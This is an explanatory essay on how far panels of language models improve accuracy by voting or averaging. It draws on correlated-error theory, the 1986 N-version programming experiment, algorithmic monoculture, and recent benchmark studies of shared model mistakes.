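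Suppose four models are right 70% of the time on average and their error correlation is 0.5. Under Liu's assumed distribution of difficulty, all four are wrong on 12.3% of problems, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. But if each wrong model has an even chance of giving the common wrong answer, all four give it on 0.8% of problems. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every wrong model gives it and the figure stays at 12.3%. The argument for trusting unanimity is therefore much stronger for problems with many possible answers, such as a calculation, than for a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

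Liu used a more detailed version of the formula, which allows for several common wrong answers, to predict the panel's accuracy on seven tests. The average error was 2.8 percentage points. The largest was on AIME 2025, where the predicted accuracy was 53% and the actual accuracy was 43%. Measuring the models' accuracy and error correlation for the prediction takes a few hundred questions with known answers.

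Liu's case study of unanimous errors reports none on 530 mathematics problems and six on the 198 graduate science questions. Two of the six were grading artefacts, in which the models' correct answer was formatted differently from the official one. The zero is doubtful, because the paper's main results put unanimous errors at 0.4% on MATH-500, or about two problems, and at 4.0% on OlympiadBench, or about 27. Unanimous errors were still rare on most of the mathematics tests, but they reached 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where every question has ten options.

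In the four remaining science cases, Liu found that the models had followed the same convention or assumption. For example, all four models assumed that an absorption line in a spectrum was the well-known 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, while the official answer was cold gas between the stars.

The panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. That is an error rate of 23%, or 15% if the two grading artefacts count as correct. On MATH-500 the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. Someone who relies on unanimity needs to know the error rate among unanimous verdicts, not among all questions, and that rate differs greatly between subjects.

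### Crowds of models estimating quantities

The jury argument works well for numerical estimates because errors in opposite directions cancel. The standard human example is a 1906 contest to guess the weight of an ox. Francis Galton found that the crowd's median guess was close to the true weight.

*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to estimate the weight of people and small objects and the price of products from photographs, with 100 photographs in each category. The median of the three estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses, similar to the 65% an earlier study found for human crowds. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, and the median was closer to the true weight than the guesses were on average.

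Comparing a median of three estimates with the typical guess gives the median a built-in advantage, because at least one of the other two estimates is always at least as far from the truth. Individual models sometimes had lower errors than the panel, but no single model was best on every task. The panel's main benefit was that nobody had to pick the right model beforehand. It could not make up for missing information. Its average error on prices was 88% when the models saw only the photograph and 45% when they also had the product's title.

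Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, used stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first tried questions about historical dates and celebrities' ages, but the models already knew the answers or looked them up, so they settled on eight harder tasks. Five were Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate from general knowledge, such as how many units of blood people donate each day. The other three asked for an unnamed company's share price or subscriber numbers, based on its past figures. Each model answered every task 30 times, and a mixed panel combined ten answers from each model.

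On all eight tasks, the average of the mixed panel's answers had a smaller error than the panel's individual answers had on average. Averaging cannot increase this error, so the size of the reduction matters more than the number of tasks on which it occurred. The reduction ranged from 0.7 to 37 percentage points. It was largest on a question about the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, where the error fell from 110% to 72%. The average of Claude's answers alone was off by 41% on that question.

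The mixed panel was the most accurate on three of the eight tasks, Gemini's average on three and Claude's on two. The panel's mean error across all the tasks was 22%, against 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. That order depends heavily on the subway question, on which Gemini was off by 403%. Without it, Gemini's mean error is 12% and the panel's is 15%. The panel protected against one model's very bad answer but did somewhat worse than the best model on the other tasks, which is a sensible trade if a large error would be harmful.

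A much larger study found smaller gains. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where an answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

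Here μ is the model's overall tendency to guess high or low, c is its further average error on that question, and u is what varies from one run to the next. Averaging many runs removes only u, and in the median model c made up 91% of the variation in error. Combining 30 runs of one model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

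Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a panel of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than panels that each repeated one of the five. This supports the claim that different models make partly different mistakes. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly beat the most accurate model. All the models were small or medium-sized and had extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to the leading models.

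### Forecasts and contaminated training data

Forecasts allow a direct comparison with human crowds. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues asked 12 language models for the probabilities of 31 future events and took the median forecast for each. The accuracy of these medians was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters, though with only 31 questions a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The events had not yet happened when the models were asked, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data.

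Many later tests use questions that are already settled, so a model may remember the result. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured this effect with 15 models and 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on events. Of these, 94 were clean, meaning they were settled after every model's training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended and 44% of those settled later. The average forecast of five small models had 35.8% more error than that of ten large ones on the initial set of 208 questions, most of them not clean, and 8.9% more on the clean questions.

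Douven scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the initial set, the plain average of all 15 models scored 0.266, slightly better than the best single model at 0.273. On the clean questions, the average scored 0.313. Some of the panel's apparent accuracy on the initial set may have come from pooling what different models had memorized.

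Two methods that learned from earlier questions how to combine the models did better on the clean set, scoring 0.241 and 0.264, and both beat every single model. The gain was modest in absolute terms. Every single model did worse than a constant answer of 50%, and only one of the two learned methods did better. Human traders were far more accurate. On the initial set, market prices from August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, scored 0.132, about half the error of the models' average. Douven attributes the contrast with the 2024 result to the difference between the earlier forecasters, who gave separate predictions, and traders, who react to news and to one another's bets.

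Contamination could also affect the evidence from mathematics and science, since Liu's tests all use published problems. If several models had memorised an answer, they would agree on it, and their agreement would look like a successful check of the reasoning. On new problems, the same panel might agree less often, or its agreement might be less reliable.

Contamination strengthens one argument for panels, because it makes the best member harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place on Douven's initial set to ninth on the clean one, while the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Ninety-four questions are too few for a stable ranking, so some of this movement is probably chance. But a user who picked a single forecaster by its record on old questions could easily have picked a poor one.

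## The case that similar machines count as few experts

Systems built separately can still make the same mistakes, as software engineers learned long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes a much earlier version of the idea from Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended checking a calculation by giving it to separate "computers" (the word then meant people), preferably using different methods.

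In theory, the method could greatly reduce failures. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, using fifteen conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult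 any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

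The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, which is less than 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Under the same assumption, three or more programs would be expected to fail together less than once, but this happened 704 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

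Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so sharing a university did not explain the result. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the failures were independent, we would expect the two programs to have less than one in common.

### Why separate programs fail together

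About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the three are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two and zero when it does not. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

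Some inputs are simply harder than others, and this alone is enough to make failures coincide. Suppose programs fail on 0.1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose that all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program has a 10% chance of failing. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. In general,

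P(both fail) = m² + v

where m is the average chance of failure and v is the variance of that chance across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had published a theory of this kind in 1985. It does not require the programmers to communicate or even to make the same mistake. The students' own reports fit it, since they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

### The dispute over the experiment

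Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejected the experiment as a test of his method. He described a strict process in which a coordinating team handles all questions in writing, the programming teams have no direct contact, and the specification can require them to use different languages, algorithms and tools. Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with a six-page specification and too little testing. In their own experiment, six teams each used a different language, and the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

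Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still cause both to fail on the same input. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for variety than theirs. On program quality, their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though Kelly may have chosen difficult test cases.

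Their strongest evidence was a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one used at UCLA. A group that included Kelly analysed the failures and also rejected the hypothesis that they were independent. Stricter methods may well remove some shared faults, as the critics believed, but the critics had not shown that such methods make the remaining failures independent.

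Joseph raised a different objection, which depends on how people use the vote. Knight and Leveson counted a panel as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that a panel gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has failed too. That is true of an aircraft that must keep flying, but the Gothenburg signals turn red when their two programs disagree, and a red light is safe. A panel of language models is like the signals if a person can take over whenever the models disagree.

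Voting can still help when programs do not fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote among three, about an 18-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also found clear evidence that using different programs improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

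### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input trial, 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

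Changing the language or the developer often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

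Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times, so much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. Voting also cannot help when two of the three programs share the geometrical mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

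### Many firms, one algorithm

Shared errors can also do harm when the decision-makers never vote. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. An unexpected change could make them all fail at once, and an applicant whom the algorithm rejects could be turned away everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also lower the average quality of decisions in normal conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

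In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants, using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

To see how the paradox arises, suppose one applicant is excellent and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks her first with probability 0.6, the algorithm ranks her first with probability 0.8, and each otherwise ranks her last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

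| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use it, each has a 0.40 chance of hiring the applicant, compared with 0.42 if both keep their recruiters. If the shared algorithm overlooks her, both firms miss her, whereas two recruiters give her two separate chances.

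Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different people first, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. Second, a firm that hires after a competitor must benefit when the competitor's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

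The known losses are often small. In one of their examples with three applicants, the total quality of hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The paradox also requires the algorithm to be only moderately better than the recruiters. In the example above, the paradox disappears if the algorithm spots the excellent applicant more than 84% of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and under another, sharing can even be better when there are 15 applicants. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The argument therefore gives a reason to value a second independent opinion, but it does not show that sharing an algorithm is usually harmful.

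### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli uses it to estimate that nine models amount to about two.

Score each member 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let v be the variance of one member's score. If k members err independently, the variance of their average score is v/k. If their scores have an average correlation of r, each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different members adds a covariance of rv to the sum, and the variance of the average becomes

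v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The effective number of votes is the number n of independent members whose average would vary by the same amount. Setting v/n equal to this expression gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of k members is worth k independent votes when r = 0 and one vote when r = 1. With r = 0.4, three members are worth 1.7 votes, nine are worth 2.1 and a hundred are worth 2.5. As k grows, n approaches a limit of 1/r, so no panel with r = 0.4 can be worth more than 2.5 independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found a similar limit for numerical estimates, where a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

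The formula gives the exact precision of a plain average of numerical estimates of equal quality, but it is only a summary for votes. The variance of a vote share does not determine how often the majority is right, which depends on how the errors come to be shared.

### An error that more votes cannot remove

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the accuracy of a majority when all members share one hidden factor. This factor could be anything that makes a question misleading to every member, such as a mistake that is common in the text they learned from. For each question, member i has a hidden score

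Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

Here W is the factor shared by all members, and εᵢ is particular to member i. W and all the εᵢ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between the hidden scores of any two members is ρ. A member with accuracy p answers correctly when its score is no higher than Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an accuracy of 0.8, this cutoff is about 0.84.

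Once W takes a particular value, the only remaining differences between members are their independent terms εᵢ. In a very large panel these balance out, so the majority is right if each member has a better than even chance of being right at that value of W. This is the case when √ρ · W is below Φ⁻¹(p). The majority is therefore wrong whenever W is above Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, which happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

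With an accuracy of 0.8 and a hidden correlation of 0.6, the error rate of a majority vote falls towards about 14% as members are added, compared with 20% for one member. Most of this small improvement comes early. A vote of three is wrong about 17% of the time and a vote of nine about 15%, while votes of independent members would be wrong 10% and 2% of the time. A hidden correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since it is close to the average that Li and Hai estimated for models from different families.

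### Two different correlations

The hidden correlation ρ and the correlation r in the formula for effective votes are different numbers, even for the same panel. The hidden scores can take any value, but an observer sees only whether each one falls above or below the cutoff. Two members may have very similar scores that happen to fall on opposite sides, so one is right and the other wrong. Recording only right and wrong discards part of the similarity, which makes r smaller than ρ. For members with an accuracy of 0.8, Li and Hai's model gives these values:

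| Hidden correlation ρ | Right-or-wrong correlation r | Most effective votes possible (1/r) | Error of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 9.5 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 17% |

Confusing the two correlations can cause serious mistakes. Putting the right-or-wrong correlation of 0.37 into the error formula gives 8% instead of 14%, and putting the hidden correlation of 0.6 into the formula for effective votes gives a maximum of 1.7 votes instead of 2.7. The relation between them also changes with accuracy. At a hidden correlation of 0.6, the right-or-wrong correlation is 0.37 for members who are right 80% of the time but about 0.27 for members who are right 95% of the time. A lower right-or-wrong correlation among stronger models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have less in common.

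### How general the limit is

The 14% figure also depends on the shared factor being normally distributed. Karge describes another model, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². With an accuracy of 0.8 and π = 0.6, it is 0.36, almost the same as in the third row of the table. But when the leader is wrong, each voter has only a 32% chance of being right, so a large majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single voter, and voting doesn't improve accuracy.

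With weaker influence (π = 0.3), the correlation is 0.09, and each voter still has a 56% chance of being right when the leader is wrong. The majority's error therefore falls towards zero as the panel grows, even though the panel can never be worth more than about 11 effective votes. In Li and Hai's model, by contrast, any positive correlation leaves some error that adding members cannot remove. The average correlation is therefore not enough to predict how accurate a large panel will be.

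Other results also depend on how the voters' judgements are correlated. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one model of equally competent jurors, positive correlation makes the jury less accurate, and adding jurors can reduce its accuracy further until the jury reaches a certain size. But Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that with a suitable voting rule, a very large group still reaches the right answer if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the group grows. The average covariance would become small if voters shared errors only with members of their own household, because almost every pair of voters in a large population comes from different households. It would probably not become small in a panel that grew by adding more models trained on the same text.

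## How often language models are wrong together

Researchers measure how much language models share errors by giving many models the same questions and recording which questions each one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used such records from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

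Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong answer on questions both had missed. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Real pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce a match 12.7% of the time, and real pairs averaged 42.3%. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

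Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models give the same wrong answer, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. People who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney, for example, even when they haven't copied from each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, the rate at which other models' wrong answers to the same question match. It also measures separately how often two models are both wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same answer when both are wrong.

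Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the difference is harmless, since 20 good recruiters would also agree that certain applicants were unsuitable.

### Nine judges on three datasets

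Kohli's estimate of two effective votes comes from three datasets that test reading and everyday reasoning. In two of them, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the first might be "A woman is pulling a suitcase through an airport" and the second "She is about to fly." Some people would say the second follows, and others that she may have just landed. The third dataset asks which of two explanations better fits a short story. For every item, 100 people had already answered, and Kohli counted their most common answer, the human majority label, as correct.

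| | MNLI (sentence pairs) | SNLI (sentence pairs) | AlphaNLI (explanations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-model vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if members erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

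The best member was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The vote matched the first and lost clearly to the second.

To get the predicted accuracy, Kohli recorded how often each model gave each answer when a particular answer was correct, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew each model's vote independently at those rates. The prediction therefore accounts for differences in how hard people find the items. These differences explained less than 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, and 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of disagreement instead of three. But an item can be easy for people and hard for every model, and the resulting errors would count as unexplained dependence. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence about why the models fail together, although someone relying on the vote loses accuracy whatever the reason.

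All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. It was 1.99 on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two replies to a user.

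A vote can be useful even when its effective number is small. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt for checking product labels in online shops. By the same formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any of its members. Even two or three independent votes can improve on one if the members are similar in accuracy. In Kohli's SNLI test, by contrast, the best member was more than six points ahead of the panel, so weaker members often outvoted it when it was right.

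### Are people more independent?

People share errors too, so two effective votes from nine models is a poor result only if nine people would do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would give 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated the annotators by drawing ten labels at random from the pool of human answers to each item.

This procedure makes people look better than they are. If some annotators consistently read the items in the same unusual way, their answers are correlated, but drawing every label afresh removes that correlation. The human majority label is also the answer key, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. A large enough human panel would therefore almost always be scored as right, even on items where the majority is wrong.

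The simulated panels had ten members instead of nine, which makes little difference. Working back through the formula gives average error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 for the human labels, so nine people would count as 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes. Models therefore depart from the majority view together much more than randomly drawn human labels do. These data cannot show whether models are less independent than nine particular people, such as nine doctors from the same medical school.

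Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on samples from the same three datasets and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also asked how many randomly drawn human labels would match the spread of human opinion as closely as the panel of models did. By that measure, the 32 models were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They estimate that adding similar models, however many, would not raise the highest figure much above 4. The same panels were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people when the comparison instead matched how varied the models' departures from human opinion were.

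A panel of models can score low for matching the spread of human opinion and still give the majority answer. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers, and all 32 models give the most popular one. The panel matches the human majority label but shows none of the disagreement, so under the formula it is equivalent to about 2.1 people. Someone who wants the majority answer therefore needs a different figure from someone who wants to know how divided people are.

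### When every member is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that correlations between pairs are the wrong thing to measure. A majority vote, a weighted vote and a program that decides which model to ask all return an answer that some member gave, so none of them can be right more often than

1 − β

where β is the all-wrong rate. The limit does not cover methods that produce a new answer, such as averaging numerical estimates.

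Chen compared 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from the MATH-500 test. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so even a perfect way of choosing among their answers would have scored only 94.8%. That is 11.2 points above the best single model, which scored 83.6%.

Chen also tried to predict the all-wrong rate from the correlations between pairs of models. The hidden-score model described above, with a separate correlation for each pair, predicted 2.3%, and a simpler version with one shared factor predicted 2.1%. In an earlier version of the analysis, the hidden correlation, which averaged 0.78, was confused with the right-or-wrong correlation of 0.53. That mistake made the observed rate look 32 times as high as the prediction, when the true ratio was about 2.5.

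Chen attributes the remaining difference to a few problems that every model gets wrong, however much the models usually differ. The hidden-score model allows this only if the correlation is 1. The ratio also grew with the size of the panel, from 1 for two models to 2.5 for all 67, as expected if such problems exist.

The all-wrong rate is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Marking may also account for part of this rate. In Liu's tests, Qwen3-235B solved all but about seven of the 500 MATH-500 problems at least once in twelve attempts. Chen's pool included a version of the same model, which could probably sometimes solve at least ten of the 17 problems. Chen's best model also scored nearly 12 points below the majority answer of Liu's Qwen. This suggests that Chen marked answers more strictly or gave the models less favourable settings.

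### Why pairs are not enough

The mathematical part of Chen's argument does not depend on those 17 problems. The table compares two panels, each with three members, A, B and C. It shows who is wrong on each of four equally common kinds of yes-or-no question.

| Kind of question | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
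| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, every member is wrong half the time. Any two members of a panel are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pairwise error correlation is zero. But all members of the second panel are wrong together a quarter of the time, which never happens in the first. Individual error rates and pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to distinguish the two panels.

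A low all-wrong rate means that at least one panel member usually gives the correct answer, but not that most members do or that anyone can pick it out. In the same table, the first panel has a ceiling of 100%, but its majority is right only on the first kind of question, or 25% of the time. The second panel has a ceiling of 75%, and its majority is right 75% of the time.

### Colombian law and Fermi problems

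In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't report how much agreement to expect by chance, which would be high on questions that only two or three models missed.

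Their conclusion that majority voting does not help is true by comparison with the best model. But the average member scored 74.6%, nearly ten points below the vote, which beat 11 of the 15 models.

The five questions that every model missed are weak evidence of shared misconceptions about the law. One relied on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a specific answer.

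Fortuna and Bertalanič's study used Fermi problems without answer options. When two different models each answered the same question once, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula for effective votes, 30 answers with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones, compared with about 1.1 for 30 answers from one model.

Some of this comes from a shared tendency to pull estimates towards roughly a million. All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. But for the median model, this trend explained only 17% of the variation in average error between questions. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, different models' average errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, so the models tended to be wrong in the same direction about the same quantities.

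### Does mixing developers help?

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. Kohli found that sharing a developer made little difference. Error correlation averaged 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between the others, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, where error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

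Even a real drop in correlation may do little good. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show why. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is their error correlation, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36, they are wrong together 4.2% of the time. If one is replaced with an equally accurate model from another family and r falls to 0.26, this drops to 3.3%. But if the new model is wrong 15% of the time and r is still 0.26, the figure is 4.3%, so the switch does not reduce shared errors.

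Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

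The Fermi study supports the same conclusion. Among panels of five different models, the panel's error closely followed the average error of its members, with a correlation of 0.98, and had almost no relation to how similar the members' errors were. The models differed a lot in accuracy, so the result may be weaker for panels of models with similar accuracy. For most panels, though, accuracy is probably the first thing to look for in a new member.

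### Disputed answers

Some answers marked wrong are not errors. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's models missed, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and only five from the third on which they disagreed least. A model that disagrees with a narrow human majority may be reading the item reasonably. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation between the models' errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

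Models can also appear to be wrong together because the test itself contains errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the answer keys of two widely used tests, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, had passed into later benchmarks built from them. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, in some cases because the test was flawed.

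Wrong answer keys distort the results most for strong models. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and a model answers those questions correctly. Those questions make up 5% of the recorded errors if the model is marked wrong on 40% of the test, but 20% if it is marked wrong on 10%. Good models would then seem to share more errors because they agree on the right answer. This could explain part of the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and matching errors. It is less likely to explain the Fermi results. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

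The correlation between judges may also depend on the source of the labels. Thirteen judges in *RoPoLL* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets with human reference labels and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. The datasets also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

### Answer options and newer models

Multiple-choice questions can make shared failure look more or less common than it is. A tempting wrong option leads models to the same mistake, while lucky guesses make it rare for a whole panel to be wrong. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. Lucky guesses raise the highest accuracy possible from choosing among the panel's answers, but nobody could tell them from the other guesses.

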